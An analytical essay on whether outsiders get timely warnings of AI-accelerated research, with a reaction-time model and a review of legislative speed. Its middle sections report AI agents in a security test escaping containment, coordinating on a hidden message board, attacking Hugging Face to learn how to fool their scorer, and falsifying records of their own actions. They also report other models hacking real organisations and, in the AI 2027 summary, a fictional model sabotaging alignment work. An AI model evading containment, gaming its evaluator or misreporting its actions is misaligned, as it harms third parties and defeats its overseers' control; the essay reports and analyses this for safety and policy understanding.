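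Financial law can also require a company to disclose information. To sell shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a document called an S-1 that describes its business and risks. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. This requirement may weaken the claim that such evidence stays secret, at least for companies that want to go public.

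In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a sequel subtitled *The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

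One company has announced that its agents' success rate doubled in seven months, which suggests it isn't determined to hide its progress. But the figures are hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. They may choose harder tasks as the agents improve, so that the rise understates the real gain, or they may learn which tasks suit agents, so that the rise overstates it. Outsiders would need to see the tasks to find out.

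Despite this publicity, METR's result surprised many people who follow AI closely. Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, bigger than the attack on Hugging Face. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others hadn't seen it coming. Insiders had been saying for months that their private information pointed this way, and Amodei had published an essay in September urging the industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, six weeks before METR published.

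He has a point, and it weakens the claim that the acceleration was hidden. But outsiders had a sensible reason to discount what they heard, because a company about to sell shares benefits when investors believe its models are improving very fast. METR had no such interest, so people took the same message more seriously when it came from METR.

Google DeepMind's public account is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. If that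 is right, the hidden-progress argument may so far fit one or two companies better than the whole industry, which would help explain METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers.

Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Both statements could be true, because new ideas get harder to find and AI might be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. Alternatively, Google's research may have sped up during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the company's records.

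## Evidence that reaches outsiders from inside AI companies

Outsiders may be able to see warning signs even if AI automates science first. The most serious AI incident of 2026 mainly involved an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and more than a hundred pages about it are now public. That summer, employees of AI companies also warned the public, and the companies announced scientific results that showed how capable their models had become. Outsiders may therefore not have to wait for office agents to fail or employers to stop hiring. How reassuring this is depends on who saw each sign, how soon they saw it, and whether they could check it.

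### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards it puts on its public products. It tried to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

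Both precautions failed. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The attackers ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

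The agents seem to have gone this far because many had tasks that they could not complete honestly. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had found a way to get the answers by cheating. But they had read that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

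This fully qualifies as a warning shot, and OpenAI itself calls it one. The agents broke out of a contained environment and put great effort into tampering with their own scoring, as Carlsmith had predicted badly aligned agents would. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then joined it. Leech and Fraser (2026) estimate in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* that around 50 agents declined to take part, but none of them alerted a human.

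OpenAI's dated account makes it possible to compare what the agents did with what people knew.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training, agents look for ways around their lack of internet access and start leaving one another messages | OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet | One internal team at OpenAI sees some of this activity |
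| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down | OpenAI's security staff, who tell the software's maker about a flaw the next day |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its security tests, and agents regain internet access | OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed |
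| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to connect their agents with the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility | The public |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the message board at a security conference | The public |
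| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and Wijk and colleagues publish theirs | The public |

Hugging Face quickly announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. About ten days after the intrusion, Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's models were behind it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

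The earlier signs took much longer to become public. OpenAI's internal team saw agents using the message board in late May, about ten weeks before the public heard about it. Leech and Fraser count three times when OpenAI detected security problems or misbehaviour and dismissed them or failed to pass them on. OpenAI concedes most of this, writing that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

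OpenAI held the records, but the people in charge hadn't put them together. If a regulator had asked OpenAI's leaders on 6 July whether its agents were conspiring to escape their tests, they might have honestly given the wrong answer. This differs from the usual worry about internal models, which is that the company knows something outsiders do not.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which software reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote down much of what they were doing. But the estimate may be too optimistic, because it applies a system improved since the incident to an incident OpenAI already understands.

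### What outsiders could check

Outsiders rarely have their own evidence when an AI company's internal model misbehaves, but Hugging Face did. On 29 July it published a long account with code and records from its systems, which other security experts could examine without trusting OpenAI. By then OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did to its own systems, and knew nothing of their messages or reasoning, or of what had happened in May.

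Outsiders needed OpenAI's cooperation for that, and other AI executives were soon demanding it. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). It also invited Wijk and colleagues to investigate. They took no payment and spent six days on its premises, where OpenAI had first planned on two, working with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI asked them back twice to look at more data, and both times they considerably expanded and revised their findings. A single short visit would therefore have produced a noticeably worse account.

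The investigators acknowledge several limits on their work. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information, though they say that, with one stated exception, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to request data because they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. The transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators write that they cannot rule out that it misled them.

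In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the record of some of their own actions. The cases investigators found were small and obvious tests, but subtle falsification would have been harder to find. Leech and Fraser report that Greenblatt expects such incidents to become even harder to understand.

The independent account was still useful because it disagreed with the company's. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think learning how to trick the scorer mattered more. The difference is important for judging future models. Looking up answers is a familiar kind of cheating, and better-designed tests might prevent much of it. An agent that studies its scorer in order to deceive it is much closer to the strategic system Carlsmith described.

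OpenAI's report also left out the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI has answered some of these questions itself, but nobody independent has checked its answers.

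The attack meets most of the criteria for legible evidence, though it took six weeks to do so. Everyone could see it, and OpenAI's admission settled whose AI had done it. The public probably had the most trouble recognising the larger danger. Leech and Fraser list common misunderstandings, such as that the agents were just following instructions to hack things, or that a badly designed test was entirely to blame.

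Wide public use would probably not have revealed this behaviour any sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol was already heading for release when it joined the attack, but OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the test used ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Customers also rarely run thousands of agents for days on impossible problems. Even rare behaviour eventually appears with enough users, but this evidence suggests that an internal test can expose a fault that a public product would mostly hide.

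### Without an outside victim

Before 11 July, agents had already reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal service. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about a security flaw but told the public nothing. This suggests that the public might not have heard any of this if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems.

The alert on 19 July, though, came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, and staff did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. OpenAI would therefore probably have discovered the problem by itself within about a week of the attack. It might then have described it somewhere, as it had earlier described the internal model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions. But without a victim who had gone to the police, OpenAI would have been under much less pressure to publish a 37-page report, let alone invite investigators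 in. It would most likely have published a shorter account later, on its own terms.

Anthropic's experience supports this guess. The company began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In the worst, the model obtained a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.

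The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. An incident can therefore go undetected even when it has a victim. Hugging Face, a technology company with capable security engineers, caught an attack by hundreds of agents, but a small business may well miss a single quiet intruder.

Anthropic's first review was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, it said on 9 September. The evidence of the January incident had been in Anthropic's files for more than seven months before anyone outside could know of it. Nobody had hidden it, and Anthropic found it because an accident at a competitor gave the company a reason to look.

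Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. In one set of experiments, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic made it clearer that the situation was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

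Someone who read only the July account would have blamed a badly configured computer. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting that account and for publishing the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which lets other researchers test the new explanation. But a company that discloses an incident quickly will often do so before it understands what happened, and the first account usually gets most of the attention.

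In May, Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies during security tests. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular, which ran the tests, told Google in late July, and that Google made no public announcement. The public found out in September from the Wall Street Journal. Google says that it notified the affected organisations, that the intrusions caused no damage, and that Gemini stopped each time once it identified the target as real. Google has named neither the organisations nor the model, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

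Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Information reported the story as an exclusive in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. The incident prompted a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calling for federal disclosure obligations, which did not exist at the time.

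Not all of these incidents are independent warnings. Irregular built the tests in which Claude and Gemini misbehaved, and Meta's model also escaped from an Irregular test, so much of the pattern may come from one contractor's configuration. OpenAI's agents had to find a way out, while the others mostly had one left open to them. The models still behaved differently once they were out, and those differences are evidence about the AI rather than the test setup.

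Testers from outside Anthropic made another incident public without a victim or a journalist to reveal it. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges the incident.

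Accidents may also become a poorer source of warnings as companies get better at containing their agents. After July, OpenAI began building more isolated test environments and increased its monitoring, which is plainly right. But if the next group of agents misbehaves just as badly and gets no further than an internal server, there will be no outside victim like Hugging Face to report it. One of the investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

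### Warnings from employees

People who work with internal models every day can learn what the models can do without an accident. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of several frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

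Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed by the following day. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Few people know more about unreleased models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, found it striking that staff of such bitter rivals could agree, and told Nolan that the public should treat the agreement as a warning.

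But the signatories gave the public no new evidence. They did not describe any internal model or say how fast research was moving, so readers could judge their concern only by how many well-placed people shared it. The timing makes it even harder to tell what they knew, because many may have signed in response to the widely reported attack on Hugging Face. In that case, their signatures mostly repeat a warning that was already public. David Krueger, an AI researcher, guessed that many signed out of a general unease with several causes.

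Critics of the industry often dismiss such warnings as hype. Staff who own shares in their employer gain from investors' optimism, as the company does, and calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. A company in the lead might also welcome rules that bind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives a more charitable explanation, that no company feels able to slow down alone. Companies did not resist the message, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's endorsement, in which the company agreed that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

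The charge of hype applies more to the executives than to everyone else. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when 267 of its 1,134 signatories were anonymous. An engineer who signs anonymously gets no publicity, although their shares might still rise. Salespeople also don't usually tell customers that nobody may be able to control the next version of a product.

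A better reason for caution is that signing required very little sacrifice. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Someone who expected disaster might make a bigger sacrifice, such as resigning or publishing internal evidence. The signatories have committed themselves to the view that a slowdown could become necessary, and they hold it more firmly than most of the public does, but the statement doesn't indicate how soon that might be.

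METR's finding about Anthropic's acceleration came out months after the statement and partly supported the signatories, since it concerned the process they had singled out. Here, people who listened to insiders would have had an early and roughly accurate warning about the direction of events, but not about their size.

In November Axios reported that staff at AI companies think some of the companies' internal models are unsafe to release. This claim is more specific and more useful than the July statement because it is about systems that already exist, but it is ambiguous. A model might be unsafe to release because criminals would use it to break into computers, in which case keeping it internal is a sensible precaution. Or it might be unsafe because it does things nobody asked for, in which case using it inside the company is also dangerous, as Patel argued.

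Outsiders cannot tell from such remarks which of the two the staff have in mind, and they once heard similar things about GPT-2, a far weaker model than those now sold to the public. But the Hugging Face attack makes the November claim easier to believe. The OpenAI model mainly responsible was an internal one that few of the company's staff had used, and after the attack OpenAI stopped running it and restricted access to it. So at least one internal model was unsafe, and for the more worrying reason.

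Insiders are also poor at warning about things they have not understood. The OpenAI team that saw agents on the message board in May had the best possible access, but its observation did not reach the right managers. An employee has to recognise a sign, decide that it matters more than the day's other problems, and then be willing to speak. Most of the people who signed in July had taken only the last step, and they did so alongside many others.

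### Proofs and broken ciphers

Unlike an insider's hint, a published scientific result comes with all its evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that it published the proof together with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Any mathematician can run the check without having to trust OpenAI.

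OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and the company published it eight days later. The message board took ten weeks to become public. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI immediately understood the proof's importance but did not know what the message board meant.

Outsiders can check that a theorem is true, but they cannot tell from the finished proof how much help the model had, how much computing power it used, or how many other problems it failed to solve. When Alpöge and Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, outsiders could verify the result but had to rely on their account of who did what. These missing facts are the important ones for judging how close AI is to doing research alone.

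Mathematicians have nonetheless done much to make the capability common knowledge. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, September 2026), in which they accepted that AI can now solve major problems. That largely removes the fear of looking foolish that worried Yudkowsky, though only on this question.

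The medallists, however, objected that AI companies' habit of using famous problems as benchmarks harms mathematics, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it. They were not warning about loss of control. Readers could agree with them and conclude that AI threatens a profession, as younger mathematicians felt it did, while seeing no danger to anyone else. Skill at mathematics also does not guarantee skill at AI research, since mathematics requires no laboratory and far fewer experiments than training a model does.

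Progress in cryptography is easier to recognize as a warning sign, because the ability to break ciphers is dangerous in itself. HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, was designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

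HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026). Their withdrawal is about as good a check on the attack as an outsider could hope for, since no one had a stronger motive to find a mistake in it. The attack did no harm because nobody was using HAWK yet. Specialists learned from it that a model could find in days what they had missed in years, for less than the cost of a junior researcher. The news probably meant little to most other people, who had never heard of HAWK and lost nothing when it was withdrawn.

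In autumn 2026, experts examined a higher-stakes result from an unreleased model and gave the public a clear answer within four days of its publication. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind the main quantum-resistant standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the new attack does not break those standards, though it expects the attack to improve. On 3 December, the US standards agency said it remained confident in them.

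OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish a second set of discoveries, which concern weaknesses in ciphers already in use, but told the US government about them. American officials then urged a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

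The companies announced no pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, opposed slowing the research. She wants careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause would leave defenders knowing less while people elsewhere found the same weaknesses.

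For the US government, this may be the best warning of the year. It received specific evidence of a dangerous ability directly from the companies, apparently before any attacker had used it, and it has experts who can test the claim. Governments that the companies did not brief are in a worse position, even if their banks and ministries rely on the same ciphers. The public can see that officials are worried and, after HAWK, has good reason to believe that AI can find such flaws, but it cannot check how serious these particular flaws are. Secrecy is easier to defend here than in Anthropic's dealings with METR, because anyone who could verify a working attack could also carry it out.

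## How much time each ordering leaves

The American officials who heard about the weak ciphers have some time to replace them. How much time outsiders would have after a warning about a larger danger depends partly on how soon they hear it and how fast AI is improving, because a company that hears only good news about its own research may reach that danger very quickly.

A simple model combines the two. Measure AI progress in units, where one unit is the progress that companies used to make in a month, before AI sped up their research. Suppose that a company's newest model shows a warning sign, and that the danger lies G units further on. If the company makes r units of progress a month, it will reach the danger after G/r months. If outsiders learn of the sign L months after the company has the model, their reaction time T, in months, is

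T = G/r − L

The values of G below are illustrative, since nobody knows how far any real sign is from any real danger. The values of r and L are at least plausible. METR's central estimate for Anthropic corresponds to an r of about 2, with 1.3 and 3 also possible, and the forecast mentioned earlier put the lag at three to six months.

Suppose a danger is two years away at the old pace, so G is 24, and the lag is three months. If research continues at the old pace, outsiders have 21 months. If it runs twice as fast, the company reaches the danger in 12 months and outsiders have 9. If it runs three times as fast and the lag grows to six months, the company reaches the danger in 8 months and outsiders have 2.

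During a fixed lag of three months, the company makes 3 units of undisclosed progress when r is 1, 6 when r is 2 and 9 when r is 3. In the case that leaves two months to react, the company has covered 18 of the 24 units before outsiders hear of the sign. Immediate disclosure would raise the reaction time in this case to eight months, the maximum, while a nine-month lag would mean the danger arrived a month before the warning.

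The generality-first ordering might leave more time because weak agents would fail in public while they were still far from dangerous. Suppose the sign comes 36 units before the danger, and research keeps its old pace for the first 24 units, roughly as Erdil and Barnett would expect, then doubles its speed for the last 12. The company takes 24 months plus 6, or 30 in total, and a three-month lag leaves outsiders 27.

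| Illustrative case | G | r | L | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research at its old pace | 24 | 1 | 3 | 21 months |
| Research at double speed | 24 | 2 | 3 | 9 months |
| Research at triple speed, with a longer lag | 24 | 3 | 6 | 2 months |
| General agents first, and research speeds up late | 36 | 1 for 24 units, then 2 | 3 | 27 months |
| General agents first, and research speeds up at once | 36 | 3 | 3 | 9 months |

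The earlier sign leaves 27 months, 18 more than the later sign does in the double-speed case. Only 6 of those months come from seeing the sign earlier, because the earlier sign would have left 15 months if research had run at double speed throughout. The other 12 come from slower research, since 24 units take 24 months at the old pace and 12 at double speed.

That pace may not last, because general agents can do AI research too. If they triple the speed of that research as soon as they appear, the company covers the 36 units in 12 months, and outsiders have 9 months. Outsiders also have 9 months in the double-speed case, where the sign came 12 units later.

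In late 2026, AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, while job losses were barely visible. The 27-month case therefore now looks optimistic, because it requires capable agents to spread through workplaces long before they help much with research.

### How long governments take

Most laws take longer than nine months, and some take longer than 27. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, 52 months after the proposal. Counting from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, may be fairer because the original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. By that count, the rules still took 32 months.

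California was much quicker with SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI companies. State legislators took it up in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year would fit within a reaction time of 21 months, but not within 9. However, the legislature had already passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Counting from February 2024, when legislators took up that bill, California needed almost two years.

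Congress has yet to pass a comparable law. Three members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and were still asking experts for comments on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the strongest of three serious bills but think its biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At double speed, companies would make 36 units of progress in that time, or three years' worth at the old pace. Even if Congress passed the bill on the day a sign became legible, most of it would start too late in every case in the table that leaves nine months or less. In the 21-month case, it would start with three months to spare.

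In an emergency, though, the draft would let the Commerce Secretary order a halt almost immediately, Hashim and colleagues report. Jacobs describes this as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If that power already exists when the warning sign appears, no time is needed to pass a law. The Secretary would still have to know which model to stop, and in July 2026 even OpenAI's leaders did not know what their own agents had been doing.

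Drafting can be the quickest part of passing a bill. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities led her to support a federal bill. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had already spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. They released a draft on 4 June (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026) and introduced its core on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

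Progress then slowed. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was still only a bill. Eight months had passed since the announcement that persuaded her, so with nine months of reaction time, Congress would have had one month left.

The White House has been faster because it sought a voluntary agreement from companies instead of a law. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that six companies signed a voluntary safety accord on 29 September. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The three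 months from signature to first deadline would fit within nine months. But the accord has no penalties, so a company that didn't want auditors could probably miss the deadline without much consequence.

Dario Amodei accepts that legislation is often slow for good reason, because governments have grave powers and should rarely use them in haste. But he argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. He worries that early policy measures are at least a year out of step with AI. At double speed, a year's delay amounts to 24 units, which is the whole distance from sign to danger in the first three cases of the table. (Amodei runs one of the companies that determine r.)

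### A science-first year

The best-known story of a science-first world is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month forecast of how an American company called OpenBrain builds superintelligence. It cannot show that any of this will happen, but it is a useful example because it gives dates for what AI the company has and what everyone else knows.

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which, by March 2027, a company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-3, that codes better than its best engineers. OpenBrain keeps both this model and the previous one to itself. By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version in a briefing, but Britain's AI Security Institute has not, because OpenBrain agreed to share models before deployment and then defined deployment as release to outsiders. In June AI makes the company's methods improve ten times as fast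 as they would without it, but overall progress is only about five times as fast because computing power still grows at its usual rate.

The public sees little of this until July, when rival companies release models that nearly match what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper and weaker than Agent-3 but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers. Outside evaluators, who get the model a week before its release, find that with some further training it could give amateurs detailed instructions for a biological weapon. Enthusiasts celebrate, sceptics list the things the model can't do, and the public mostly thinks of AI as a plot by big technology companies to steal people's jobs.

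So even in this science-first story, people get the kinds of evidence the generality-first case relies on. But that evidence arrives late and is about jobs and products. People do not know that a much stronger model is doing most of OpenBrain's research.

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Some of the company's staff suspect that it is working against them. When they add random noise to it, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as though it had been sabotaging them. They write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the New York Times in October, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. In the version of the story where the company keeps racing, superintelligence arrives in December.

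In this story, the President's advisers have at least seven months to react after their briefing. The public has five months from the release of Agent-3-mini and two from the leak, which is the first public evidence that OpenBrain may be losing control of its AI. Two months is also the shortest reaction time in the table, but secrecy is less of the reason here. The memo reaches the newspapers about a month after it is written, so publishing it at once would have given the public perhaps one more month. By the time of the leak, the company makes a year's worth of improvements in its methods every week, so a danger that would once have been years away is only weeks away.

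The government does respond within those two months. Congress sends subpoenas, and the White House puts its own people on a committee that oversees OpenBrain by expanding an existing contract, which requires no new law. Everyone knows about the warning by this point, but the people in charge still cannot agree about what it means. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, while executives argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

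Some features of the story probably make the time too short. AI 2027 says that events in 2027 might plausibly run about five times slower or faster than written, and at the slow end the two months after the leak would become ten. Erdil and Barnett would also doubt that research could speed up so much while computing power grew at its usual rate. And OpenBrain can hide its models for months partly because its rivals are so far behind. When they begin to catch up, it releases a strong model almost immediately. In late 2026 several real companies are close together, which should shorten the delay before release, although it also gives each of them a reason not to slow down.

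### Losing the power to act

A government may also lose the ability to prevent a danger before anyone can see it. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how this could happen. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote with Erdil.) The paper starts from a plan for restraining AI if governments ever decide they must. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and restrict research that would make the limit ineffective. Rival countries would check one another's compliance.

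Such a plan works only while training a dangerous model takes a large and visible cluster of chips. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips, that governments cannot find clusters of fewer than 100, and that training runs stay the same length. If the requirement falls threefold a year, developers could train such a model undetected after a little over six years. If it falls 60-fold, they could do so after about 20 months. Doubling the speed at which methods improve would halve both periods. Monitoring could fail in this way without any accident happening first.

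Training a dangerous model could by itself end the time governments have to act. A frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips to train, but it can run on a few. Its weights fit in about a terabyte, and ordinary training makes many copies of them. Barnett knows of no way for a company to prove to a suspicious foreign government that it has deleted every copy. He describes 15 developments that could weaken governments' control and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including further progress in methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

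In the reaction-time model, the deadline is therefore the last moment when a government can still prevent the danger, which may be well before the danger arrives. If that moment falls six units before the danger, outsiders in the double-speed case have six months instead of nine.

Barnett's argument makes the science-first ordering look worse. One way to enforce limits on research is to track the fairly small number of people who can advance it, which would be much less effective if AI were doing the work. He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a dangerous successor. On that definition, the critical moment might come when a company finishes an internal research model that looks harmless to everyone who uses it. On a broad reading of "substantially", some companies may already have a model that meets the definition.

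But the generality-first ordering also has a drawback that its supporters seldom consider. The more that firms, armies and households depend on AI, the more they would lose if its development stopped, and the more likely voters are to object to a halt. AI companies get richer and can lobby harder, and more chips end up in more places. Barnett acknowledges that job losses could instead turn the public in favor of a halt. Still, widespread use might give people better warnings while making it harder to act on them.

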